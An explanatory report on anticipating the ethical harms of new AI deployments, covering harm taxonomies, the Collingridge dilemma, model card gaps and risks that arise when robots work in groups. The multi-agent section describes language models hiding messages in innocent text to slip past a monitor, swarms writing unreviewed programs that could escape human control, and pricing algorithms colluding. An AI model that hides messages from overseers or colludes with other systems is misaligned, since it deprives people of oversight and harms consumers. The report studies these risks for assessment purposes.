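# Anticipating Ethical Harms from New AI Deployments

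## What it means to anticipate an ethical harm

Anticipating an ethical harm means working out, before an AI system is used, how it could hurt people or their surroundings in ways that an ordinary safety test would miss. For example, a safety engineer checks whether a delivery robot stops before it hits a pedestrian, while a wider review also covers what the robot's cameras record and whether it leaves room on the pavement for a wheelchair. AI developers, the organisations that buy their systems, and regulators all carry out such reviews. They have little evidence to work with because the system has not yet been used.

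### Harm, hazard and risk

The most exact vocabulary comes from robotics. BSI, the British national standards body, published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its central definitions. The standard defines an ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and ...". An ethical hazard is anything that could cause such a harm. An ethical risk is the probability that ethical harm will occur, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

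Some children will come to treat a talking toy as a friend, and that attachment is a hazard. If the manufacturer shuts down its servers and the toy stops talking, the child's distress is the harm. The risk depends on how often children grow attached to such toys and how strongly.

These definitions widen the scope of ordinary risk assessment but keep its procedure. *RoboTed* (2020), a case study in ethical risk assessment, describes the usual order, in which assessors identify the hazards, judge how much damage each could do and whether the risk is acceptable, and then turn to measures to reduce the risk. A hazard missed at the start is therefore never assessed or reduced, however careful the later steps are, and most of the difficulty of anticipation is in identifying the hazards.

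BSI (2023) treats ethical hazards as a broader class than physical hazards and holds that a physical hazard implies an ethical one, but it leaves the engineering of safety to existing safety standards. A robot that breaks someone's wrist has therefore also done ethical harm, but BS 8611 is mainly useful for harms other than physical injury, such as humiliation or battery waste.

The definition of harm also leaves much to judgment. A sensor that tells a woman when her elderly father gets out of bed may comfort her and shame him. Two assessors who agree on every fact about the sensor can still disagree about whether it compromises anyone's well-being.

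### What makes a deployment novel

A deployment is novel when it differs so much from earlier ones that past experience is a poor guide to its effects. The philosopher Philip Brey, in *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017), makes a related distinction between emerging technologies and entrenched ones, such as radio or antibiotics, whose products are widely used and whose effects on society are known. Someone assessing a new radio can look at what earlier radios did, but someone assessing an emerging technology has only speculative data about its future products and uses.

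A new machine does not always bring a new kind of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that an entirely new industrial process may create pollution risks through flows of energy and material that scientists already understand. The same is true of some of AI's effects. A data centre uses electricity whether it runs a new model or an old one, and an assessor can estimate that burden from existing records.

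Conversely, an established machine becomes a novel deployment when it is used around different people. A robot that has carried boxes around a warehouse for ten years has a long record with trained adults, but none with toddlers.

Robot swarms have almost no track record. A swarm is a group of robots without a central controller, whose collective behaviour emerges from each robot's interactions with its neighbours and surroundings. Swarm engineers want this emergent behaviour, which engineers normally treat as a fault to remove. When they wrote, Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial swarm in real-world use, only of demonstrations, most of them in research projects. An assessor at that time therefore had no customers to interview or accidents to study.

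Even a list of ethical hazards compiled specifically for robots becomes outdated quickly. In its project notice for the revised standard, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI explained that new types of robot had emerged since 2016 and brought new ethical hazards.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The effects of a new technology are hard to know in advance, but waiting for them to appear makes the technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained this problem in 1980. A contributor to Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quoted a short version of his argument: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his fuller statement. In the early stages, when people can still control a technology, they do not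 know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

The effects of a new technology are hard to know early because many of them depend on how people use it, and nobody is using it yet. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how the effects appear only as firms turn a technology into products and sell them widely, and as people and institutions adjust their behaviour around them. This adjustment also makes the technology harder to change later, because some groups then have an interest in keeping it as it is. The benefits of an innovation also tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and spread thinly, so the people who gain are better placed to defend it than the people who lose are to object. For example, millions of polluting cars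 were on the road before regulators began to make them cleaner.

History shows that technology can sometimes be controlled, contrary to a strict reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites the long-term decline in fatal accidents in civil aviation and the success of industrial democracies in cutting pollution. Pollution was easier to control because it travels by mechanisms that scientists can measure. Aviation became safer because it relies on standardised equipment and technically competent operators, who can build in layers of protection and share lessons from each failure. Control has been harder where the risk depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where the new capability is diffuse and ill-defined. Many ethical harms from AI look more like these harder cases, since no instrument can detect, for example, that the residents of a care home have stopped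 talking to one another.

There are two ways to ease the dilemma. One is to learn more while change is still easy, which is the purpose of anticipation. The other is to keep change easy for longer, and Collingridge devoted much of his effort to this. Genus and Stirling list his proposals, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. For example, a hospital that tries out five robots on one ward can send them back much more easily than a hospital that has rebuilt its corridors for a fleet of them and dismissed its porters.

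### Anticipation and prediction

Anticipating an ethical harm means setting out what could happen, rather than predicting what will. For example, one might anticipate that if care homes buy companion robots, relatives might visit less often, and that a home that wants to avoid this should count visits. A prediction would claim that by a certain year most care homes will use companion robots and residents will have fewer visitors. In research policy, advocates of responsible innovation, who want public values to guide research from an early stage, use "anticipation" in this sense. Genus and Stirling report that these advocates mean exploring possibilities and analysing intended and unintended effects, and that they expressly exclude prediction.

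Anticipating a harm should be judged differently from predicting one. A prediction succeeds if it comes true, but an anticipated harm may never occur because someone took it seriously and changed the design, which is the best possible result. The fairer test of an anticipation is whether the harms that did occur had been identified early and clearly enough for someone to act on them.

Anticipation still has to take some account of likelihood. The list of things that could conceivably go wrong with a household robot is endless, and a manufacturer with a fixed budget has to choose which to work on. The BS 8611 definition of ethical risk includes probability. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, warns against both idle speculation about products that never arrive and the conclusion that nobody can say anything about products until they arrive.

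How much an assessor has to forecast depends on the kind of issue. Some issues follow from features a technology will have in any form. People knew early on, for example, that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste whatever the reactor design. Brey calls the study of such features the generic approach. It is fairly reliable but finds few issues. In his forecasting approach, an assessor starts from projected products and uses, such as nanoparticles that deliver a drug to one part of the body, and looks for the ethical issues in each. This can find many more issues, but the findings are only as reliable as the projections. Foresight studies have often been badly wrong. In his 2017 survey, Brey judges them more reliable one to five years ahead than thirty, which is a reason to prefer short horizons.

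### From technology assessment to anticipatory ethics

Researchers have studied the effects of new technology systematically for at least half a century. The field of technology assessment examines how new technologies affect industry, the environment and society, and develops ways to steer them. For a long time, its practitioners concentrated on risks they could quantify, such as those to health or safety, and mostly left ethical questions aside. Ethicists, meanwhile, wrote mainly about technologies already in use.

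In *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, the philosopher James Moor (2005) considered genetic technology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology. He argued that the outcome of technological development is not inevitable, because people can choose collectively which technologies to have and how to use them, and he asked how well they would choose. To improve those choices, he wanted ethical review throughout development, with ethicists working beside scientists and engineers. He also wanted ethical analysis to do more than apply a general moral theory to a finished product.

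Moor did not offer a full method. Palm and Hansson (2006) proposed one in *The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)*, arguing that new technologies often raise ethical problems nobody has met before. Their assessor stays in close contact with the developers and compares the technology's projected features and consequences with accepted moral principles, using a checklist of nine issues that includes privacy, sustainability and justice. The assessment continues throughout development and does not try to look far ahead. Brey thought the idea workable but vague, since Palm and Hansson did not specify what an assessor should learn from the developers or how to use that knowledge to reach an ethical finding.

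Brey's own method, anticipatory technology ethics, first separates three levels at which a technology can raise ethical issues. The questions below put each level in plain words, and the examples are his.

| Level | What it covers | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A family of related techniques, apart from any product | Which issues come with the techniques themselves? | Genetic engineering alters DNA, whatever anyone makes with it |
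| Artefact | A type of product or procedure | Which issues come with this type of product in nearly every use? | Smartphones store and pass on their users' location |
| Application | One way of using or configuring the product, in one setting | Which issues does this use raise, here, for users and for other people? | Computer games may deepen the isolation of players who already have weak social ties |

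At the technology level, Brey would mostly ask engineers, who can describe the techniques and where they are heading. For artefacts and applications, he turns to existing forecasts and to panels of experts, including historians and marketing specialists, and he accepts that ethicists may have to produce some forecasts themselves.

Issues become more specific as the assessor defines more of the setting. One service robot may do household chores, assist a disabled person or work in a factory, and each is a separate application with its own users and bystanders. Brey cautions against treating general issues as weightier merely because they are general. He thinks the fundamental questions about nuclear technology probably matter less than the specific ones about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. This makes novel deployments difficult to assess, because assessors know least about the application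 level beforehand.

The method has since moved away from prediction. In 2012 Brey described the ideal forecasting study as one that ends in a "systematic timed prediction" of possible products and uses. In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) applied his approach to climate engineering, extended reality and neurotechnology as part of TechEthos, an EU-funded research project. They found that the approach relied mainly on experts and paid too little attention to how the choice of time horizon changes which effects an assessor finds. Their revised version gives uncertainty priority over likelihood, so assessors can explore a conflict of values without first showing that it will probably arise. It also draws on the stories that lay people tell about a technology.

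### Two vacuum cleaners and a robot arm

A novel deployment can look ordinary. *GPT versus Humans* (Rousi, Mäkitalo and colleagues, 2024) describes a household invented for workshops on the ethics of cooperating robots. The owners have used two robot vacuum cleaners of the same model for some time when they buy a robot arm from a different company. The three machines have to cooperate on household jobs, and in a later version of the scenario they do so with the help of conversational generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

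*Business and ethical concerns in domestic Conversational Generative AI-empowered multi-robot systems* (Rousi, Samani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same scenario, explains why it is set in a home. The team also considered education, healthcare and care of the elderly. They chose the home because it is private and because people fill and use their living space in such different ways, whereas rules and standards govern much of what happens in a hospital. The vacuum cleaners already have a track record in this house, but the owners have no experience of all three machines working together.

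## How lists of principles and risk categories are used, and which harms they miss

An assessor reviewing the household with two robot vacuum cleaners and a robot arm would probably start with a list. Some lists consist of principles, which are general values such as fairness or transparency that an organisation asks AI developers to respect. Others are risk taxonomies, which sort known AI risks into categories such as privacy or misinformation. Anyone can download either kind of list and apply it in an afternoon to a system that nobody has used yet.

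### Working through a list

Assessors use lists of principles and lists of risk categories in much the same way. They ask of each item whether the system could cause a problem of that kind, note a concern if it could, and end the review after the last item.

For the household, the assessor might note under "privacy" that the vacuum cleaners map the rooms and that the arm's maker may receive the map. Under "environmental harm", the assessor might mention batteries. Under "discrimination", the assessor may think of nothing and write "not applicable". If the three machines between them are working all day, a grandmother who lives there might start staying in bed to keep out of their way. The list has no entry for that harm, so the assessor will record it only if another entry brings it to mind.

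*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an MIT database that gathers risks from published taxonomies and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The paper suggests that developers use the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and that organisations show due diligence by documenting how they have dealt with each relevant one. Some official impact assessments turn the same procedure into a questionnaire.

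### What the lists contain

The lists differ a good deal, so the harms an assessor finds depend partly on which list they use. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Private companies issued 19 of them and government agencies issued 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued its own.

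Jobin and colleagues found eleven recurring principles, but none appeared in all 84 guidelines. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six each appeared in fewer than half: beneficence in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. BSI's definition of ethical harm includes damage to the environment, yet 70 of the 84 guidelines had no item on sustainability that would remind an assessor to consider such damage.

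Even these counts overstate how much the guidelines agree. Jobin and colleagues grouped related words to arrive at eleven principles, and under "justice and fairness" they counted documents that mentioned equality, accessibility, diversity or the right to challenge a decision. Two of the 68 guidelines counted there may therefore lead their users to ask quite different questions.

Risk taxonomies have even more gaps. The first version of MIT's AI Risk Repository, from August 2024, drew on 43 published frameworks. According to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, the average framework mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains the repository then had, and the most complete mentioned 70%. Nearly a quarter covered less than a fifth. By December 2025 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, but average coverage had hardly changed. Slattery and colleagues put it at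 8 of 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20.

Some of those frameworks are narrow on purpose, so the average makes a careful assessor's position look worse than it is. But the figures also overstate the frameworks' coverage in one respect, because Slattery and colleagues built the 24 subdomains from the frameworks themselves. A harm that every framework leaves out therefore does not count against any of them.

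### Principles too abstract to point at anything

A list can include a relevant principle that is too vague to direct an assessor's attention to a particular harm. "Respect human dignity" is hard to disagree with, but it gives someone assessing a vacuum cleaner little idea what to look for. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that guidelines are this vague because they have to suit so many different organisations and uses.

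Mittelstadt also argues that vague principles hide disagreement. Fairness and dignity are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and reasonably disagree about what they require. One assessor may think a household robot is fair if it spends equal time on each resident's requests, while another may think it must put the resident who cannot walk first. Both can tick the box marked "fairness", and nobody will notice the disagreement until the robot has to choose between residents' requests.

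Transparency is the most popular principle, but Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines asking developers to disclose more disagreed on what to disclose. Suggestions included the source code, the system's limitations, who is responsible for it, and how much money had gone into AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions.

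Doctors work with four principles that closely resemble those in AI guidelines, but Mittelstadt argues that medicine does not rely on the principles alone. Over a long period, ethics committees, licensing boards and detailed codes of conduct have turned them into rules and precedents, and clinicians seldom appeal to the principles directly. AI developers had no comparable institutions when he wrote. They also lacked a shared aim like the patient's health, and they might never see the effects of their design decisions, whereas doctors often see the effects of theirs.

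In his account, turning a principle into something a developer can use takes at least two steps. Someone has to turn the principle into norms for a type of system, and then turn those norms into requirements for one design. Each step involves new value judgments, which agreement on the principle does not justify. An assessor who has only the principle must take both steps alone, during the review.

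Mittelstadt's argument is based on a comparison between professions and a reading of the guidelines. It gives good reason to expect abstract items to miss harms, but does not measure how many they miss. Abstract items are also useful because they can apply to different kinds of systems. An item about whether a robot leaves room for a wheelchair would be more helpful than an abstract one for a delivery robot, but useless for a chatbot.

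### Categories drawn from earlier systems

Risk taxonomies are usually more concrete than principles. A category such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" is at least easy to picture. Taxonomies can be concrete because somebody has already seen or imagined the risks in them, usually in an earlier system, and this limits how useful they are for a novel deployment.

The history of the MIT repository shows how categories lag behind risks. Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. They tried to sort risks from the other frameworks into its six areas, but many did not fit, most often because they concerned system failures, security weaknesses, or weak governance and competition between developers. The team repeatedly changed or added categories until every relevant risk fit.

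In August 2024 the repository had no category for harms from AI systems that affect one another. An assessor reviewing a robot swarm in January 2025 would have found no heading for the way the robots influenced each other, even in this repository, the largest collection of AI risks then available. The team added a category called "multi-agent risks" in April 2025. Five of the 74 frameworks now in the repository mention such risks, and all five date from 2024 or 2025. The team did not count a 2025 framework on embodied AI, which covers robots, among the five.

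The MIT AI Risk Repository has added entries much faster than categories. According to the version history in its *Repository Update* (2025), it grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to over 1,700 by December 2025, while the number of subdomains rose by one. Either the original categories were nearly complete, or they are so broad that almost any risk fits.

Another approach starts from harms that have already occurred. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. For each incident, two researchers recorded who was harmed, how, and which technical or human failure led to it. The team identified 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 kinds of failure in four categories.

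Only one of the 41 harms, which the researchers called "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier literature they had reviewed. This may be partly because they began with a codebook that merged two existing taxonomies, and people who already have a set of labels tend to use them. The finding shows that the old labels could describe nearly all the new incidents, but not that anyone using the old lists would have expected them.

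Categories built from incidents also miss the harms that incident records leave out. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years rarely appear. There is also no particular day on which a slow harm comes to light and newspapers report it, as there is with a deepfake scam.

### One system at a time

Most entries describe something that one AI system does, usually to the person using it. Such entries suit a chatbot, and Slattery and colleagues observe that most frameworks concentrate on language models. They suit the household less well, because an assessor could review each vacuum cleaner and the arm separately, answer every question correctly, and never consider the three together.

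Slattery and colleagues cite an example from work by Lewis Hammond and colleagues on multi-agent risks. Driving models trained on American and on Indian conventions for giving way to an emergency vehicle blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all had the goal of clearing a path. A separate review of each model could have found that it followed its own convention and missed the harm, which came from putting the models on the same road.

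The repository cannot easily represent such cases because its entries do not record how one risk affects another. A second scheme classifies each risk by its cause, including whether a human or an AI system is responsible. About a fifth of the risks fall under "other", which covers both risks that arise from interaction between people and AI and risks whose source was unclear. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is a simplification, since many risks arise from a combination of human decisions and machine behaviour.

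Lists that focus on the user can also miss harm to other people. Li and colleagues found that most of the generative AI incidents they studied harmed people who had not used the system, such as someone whose face appeared in a fake video. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analyzed 639 AI incidents of all kinds and found that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system. A list covering only harms to users would therefore have worked fairly well for the incidents in the earlier analysis but badly for generative AI.

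### What developers write and what goes wrong

The best evidence on which harms people overlook comes from model cards, the short documents that developers publish to describe their AI models. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They compared the risks in the cards with those that researchers write about and with harms that had occurred.

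Of 461,181 model cards, only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, limitations or something similar. About 85% of those sections had no real content. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the template's request for details unchanged, and most of the other empty sections only referred to another card. Copying was also very common, and only 2,672 cards with unique text remained after Rao and colleagues removed duplicates.

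The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to identify each risk mentioned in those cards, and checked its output against human judgments. This produced 3,588 distinct risks. They then merged the ones that were too similar, which left 2,863 in the catalogue.

Rao and colleagues compared developers' concerns with 967 risks from an early version of the MIT repository, representing researchers' concerns, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, representing real harms. The database collects reports of AI failures, mostly from the news. They sorted all three sets into the repository's seven domains. Developers' concerns were heavily concentrated in two of these. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks developers mentioned, compared with 27% of incidents, and system failures and limitations made up 37%, compared with 24% of incidents.

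| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The gap between the risks developers identify and the harms seen in incidents is widest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up most of the incidents in that domain and 15% of all incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

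Rao and colleagues think that developers and researchers both underestimate harms that depend on human behaviour, because that behaviour is unpredictable. Developers are at a particular disadvantage because they mostly see a model in tests, so they report the problems that tests reveal, such as poor performance on texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). A model that generates faces for a fraudster is working as intended, and the better it works, the more useful it is for fraud, so someone looking for malfunctions will miss this harm.

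One developer came close to identifying the risk of deepfake scams. Its card for a text-to-video model accurately listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which such scams need. But the entry does not mention a victim or a situation, and Rao and colleagues judge it too vague to help anyone prevent the harm.

The comparison has weaknesses. The developers' percentages count all 37,401 mentions of risk, including copies, so a sentence that a thousand developers pasted into their cards counts a thousand times. The incidents reflect what journalists choose to cover, which may explain why socioeconomic harms are so rare among them. Rao and colleagues regard researchers' interest in these slower harms as farsighted. GPT-4o also did much of the sorting, and its classifications matched people's 83% of the time in a test. Sorting errors could easily explain the gap between 17% and 22% for malicious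 use, but the gap between 4% and 22% is much harder to explain that way.

A model card's author also may not know where other people will use the model. The results are therefore evidence about what developers write down for general readers. A company about to install a particular robot in a particular home ought to do better, since it knows more about the setting.

### When the list runs out

A list also gives assessors a stopping point, because the review looks complete once every item has an answer. An organisation that has to prove due diligence will show the completed form. An assessor who looks for harms beyond the list has to spend time on work that nobody asked for.

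The model cards show that asking developers about risks does not guarantee that they will think about them. Developers left a request for details about risk unanswered in nearly 53,000 cards. Rao and colleagues also compared their collection with one from 2022 and found that the share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% to 14%, and that the average section was shorter. They suspect this is because many newer models are adaptations of older ones, and developers reuse the older models' risk sections. A copied section may well be accurate about the older model, but its author wrote it without having seen the new one.

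None of this proves that lists make people stop looking early. A developer who ignored the template might also have written nothing without it. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same system to two groups, give only one of them a list, and compare how many harms each group found that were not on it. If the group with the list found fewer, the list would be discouraging people from looking further. A third group could write down its own ideas before consulting the list. This order is sensible for assessors anyway, because it takes little extra effort and would reduce any loss from stopping early.

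### What lists do well

One argument for lists is that they take little time and effort to use. An assessor can go through a list of 24 subdomains in one meeting, without recruiting participants or building a prototype. Without a published list, a small company might do no ethical review.

Lists also preserve what people have learned from earlier harm, most clearly in medical ethics. Mittelstadt recounts how the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. A doctor who reads the resulting rules does not have to rediscover why patients must consent. Software has fewer such rules, but an engineer who has never thought about data leaks can read in a taxonomy that other systems have leaked personal data.

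Specialists tend to see the risks closest to their own work. Fewer than 1% of the risks that developers mentioned concerned overreliance or loss of human agency. The MIT repository has two subdomains on those subjects, which any developer using it would have had to consider. Rao and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use taxonomies as "cheatsheets" to make their risk assessments more complete. Familiar harms also remain common, with the two domains that developers wrote about most accounting for just over half of the recorded incidents.

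Shared categories also give people a common vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which may refer to a model leaking its training data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another. A buyer and a supplier who use the word in these two senses can agree that a system protects privacy without realising that they mean different things. People can also use shared categories to connect different kinds of record. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) describes a tool that displays the risks, past incidents and governance documents for a given subdomain side by side.

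For a system that closely resembles earlier ones, these are strong reasons to use a list, and a longer list is usually better. These reasons are weaker for a novel deployment, where the harms that matter may not be on any list.

### Filing a harm and finding it

A taxonomy may have a place for every harm that has come up, as its defenders often point out, but an assessor has to think of a harm before classifying it. The grandmother who stays in bed to avoid the robots would fit under "loss of human agency and autonomy". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that this subdomain includes AI systems making decisions that reduce people's control over their lives. Once someone has described her situation, classifying it takes a few seconds. An assessor who had only the heading would have had to imagine the grandmother, the three robots and the long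 day indoors.

Classifying a harm means choosing a category for a harm that has already been described, whereas finding one means using a category to work out what harm a particular system could cause. A broad category makes classification easier because more harms fit it, but it makes finding harms harder because it gives less guidance about what to look for.

A risk category can fit a harm without helping anyone anticipate it. In an early entry in the AI Incident Database, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray, a strong pepper spray, and injured workers. Rao and colleagues correctly use the case as an example of a harm in the domain of system safety, failures and limitations. But the words "lack of capability or robustness" are unlikely to have prompted a warehouse manager to look for bear spray.

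A category may even include harms that it does not describe. Rao and colleagues also sorted their catalogue with DeepMind's taxonomy, which has no category for a model's own technical failings. Risks with no clear place ended up under "representation and toxicity harms", which grew to over 62% of the total.

A good fit after the event is weak evidence that a list helps people anticipate harms. Slattery's MIT team kept revising its categories until all the relevant risks fitted, so the fit was guaranteed. Stronger evidence would come from assessors who used a list before a system's release and wrote down harms that later occurred. The team has not yet run even the easier test of whether outsiders can reliably sort new risks into the categories.

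The same distinction affects how an assessor should write down a concern. "Possible loss of autonomy" repeats the heading and gives a designer nothing to change. Rao and colleagues propose that any description of a risk should at least include the situation in which the harm might occur. "The gripper could puncture a pressurised can and spray the workers nearby" would meet that standard, but an assessor can write it only after thinking of that situation.

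## Harms that arise only when robots work as a team

A group of robots can cause harm even when each robot behaves well on its own. Suppose a hospital programs its delivery robots to fall in behind any robot they meet, to prevent collisions. Twelve of them may then form a convoy that a patient on crutches cannot get past. Testing one robot would not reveal the problem, because it would have no other robot to follow.

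### Group behaviour and local decisions

The convoy is an emergent behaviour. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use this term for behaviour that a system of interacting parts shows but that none of the parts shows on its own. They distinguish it from accumulation. An assessor can estimate the noise of twelve robots by measuring one, but cannot predict the convoy that way because it depends on how the robots respond to each other. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, similarly argue that some risks from software agents are entirely absent when the agents operate alone, and that tests of single agents cannot predict them.

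A robot swarm has no central controller, so engineers who want a certain behaviour from the whole group can only program the individual robots. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) describes this difficulty, known as the micro-macro link problem, as a fundamental challenge in swarm robotics. Assessors face it too, because they can read every line of a robot's program and still not know what a hundred such robots will do together.

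Engineers can simulate the whole swarm before deployment and measure the result, for example by how far apart the robots end up. But the results include only what the designers chose to measure. If they measured only how quickly parcels arrive, the convoy may look efficient, and the results will not show how long a patient waited to cross the corridor.

A swarm can also split if some robots move out of radio range. Strobel and colleagues warn that the separated groups may build up different information and become incompatible when they meet again. During a search for earthquake survivors, for example, one group might record a building as empty after the other has detected a voice inside it.

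### How interactions multiply

A group of n robots contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each robot can pair with n − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice. Three robots make 3 pairs, ten make 45 and a thousand make 499,500. Testing those 499,500 pairs one at a time, for one minute each, would take almost 347 days without a break.

This overstates the work in some respects. If the robots are identical, one tested pair can stand for many others. Many swarm robots also communicate only with nearby robots. If each could reach six neighbours, a thousand robots would have at most 3,000 communicating pairs at any moment. However, the formula counts only pairs, and the hospital convoy needs several robots at once, so a small pilot may never produce it.

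Robots in a swarm may not always be limited to local communication. In *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, Hauert (2026) argues that swarms should exchange information globally, or nearly so, as well as locally. Robots could then coordinate over a whole site, but many more pairs of robots would affect each other. Hauert, who leads a swarm engineering group at the University of Bristol, believes the field is close to being able to deliver ready-made systems for real environments. She also wants engineers to develop emergent behaviours that people can monitor, control and validate.

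Scale is also a problem for robots that run language models. Strobel and colleagues point out that each robot may have to process a growing history of messages, which can slow the robot down or exceed the amount of text its model accepts. One of their remedies is to summarise the history, but a summary might omit the one message about a deaf resident who cannot hear the robots coming.

### Messages that people may not be able to follow

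Robots have traditionally communicated through fixed protocols. In ROS 2, a common software platform for robots, one robot publishes data under a named topic and others subscribe to that topic. Few owners could follow this traffic, but it is predictable. Rousi and colleagues regard a protocol's limits on robots' exchanges as a safeguard.

Language models allow robots to send each other ordinary sentences instead of protocol commands. Strobel and colleagues think this makes swarms more transparent, since people could read the messages and audit the swarm's decisions. But sentences are less precise than commands. Rousi and colleagues note that models trained on different data may interpret the same instruction differently, and that a single model may not respond to it the same way twice. If two robots are told to clear the table, one may take away the plates and the other may throw out the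 tablets beside them.

A readable message may also contain hidden information. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which one language model hid information in innocent-looking text for another to decode, while a third monitored the exchange. GPT-4 passed its message undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do this. Although the experiment involved no robots and the researchers told the models to hide the information, it gives auditors reason to doubt that a clear transcript reveals everything the robots exchanged.

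Strobel and colleagues also discuss language models that write new control programs while a swarm is working. In their example, a robot's camera detects a loose bolt, but the robot has no program for tightening it. Its language model writes one and sends it to the other robots. The swarm gains a useful ability that nobody prepared it for, but it is now running software that no assessor has reviewed. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot directly verify programs written during deployment and that, in the worst case, people could lose control of such a swarm. They suggest restricting models to an approved set of commands, or letting them adjust only a few settings in a program that people have already checked. Their article is a viewpoint and reports no trial, so it helps an assessor identify these hazards but not estimate how often they would cause harm.

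### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Their agents are mostly advanced AI software, but the same distinctions apply to robots.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways, as the driving models did when they blocked an emergency vehicle. Hammond and colleagues also tested models without country-specific training, and these failed to clear a path in only 2 of 40 simulations. Training each model for its own country's roads therefore caused the miscoordination when the models met. The models only chose actions in response to descriptions of road scenes, so the experiment shows how miscoordination can arise but does not give an accident rate for real vehicles.

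Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and end up with a worse result than they could have reached by cooperating. For instance, two delivery robots from different companies might meet in a narrow alley, each programmed never to reverse for a competitor. Both would be stuck, so neither parcel would arrive and a wheelchair user could not get through.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which began using automatic pricing software in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the programs had adapted to keep prices high. Robot taxi fleets could create a similar problem if they settled into separate districts and stopped competing for passengers.

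A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another, or make it worse. A common rule about which way to pull over would have helped the driving models, but two companies that gain from obstructing each other may ignore one about alleys. Better communication between the taxi fleets could make collusion easier. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems grow more capable, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse because more capable agents are better at pursuing their own interests.

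### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also identify seven factors that can lead to these failures. The table gives a physical example of each. The missile defence system and the building robots are real cases they cite, and the others are hypothetical.

| Risk factor | What it means | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack | The arm's camera detects broken glass, but the vacuum cleaners get no warning and spread it around |
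| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group | A faulty map passes between hospital robots until none of them delivers to one ward |
| Selection pressures | Training or buyers' choices favour undesirable behaviour | A hospital keeps the fastest robots, which are the ones that cut in front of people |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other in a feedback loop | Two robots in a corridor keep moving to the same side to let each other pass |
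| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot rely on each other, or cannot abandon a commitment when they should | An American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft in 2003 |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or capabilities that its members lack | Simple robots modelled on termites build large structures without central coordination |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attackers | One hijacked robot sends malicious instructions to the rest |

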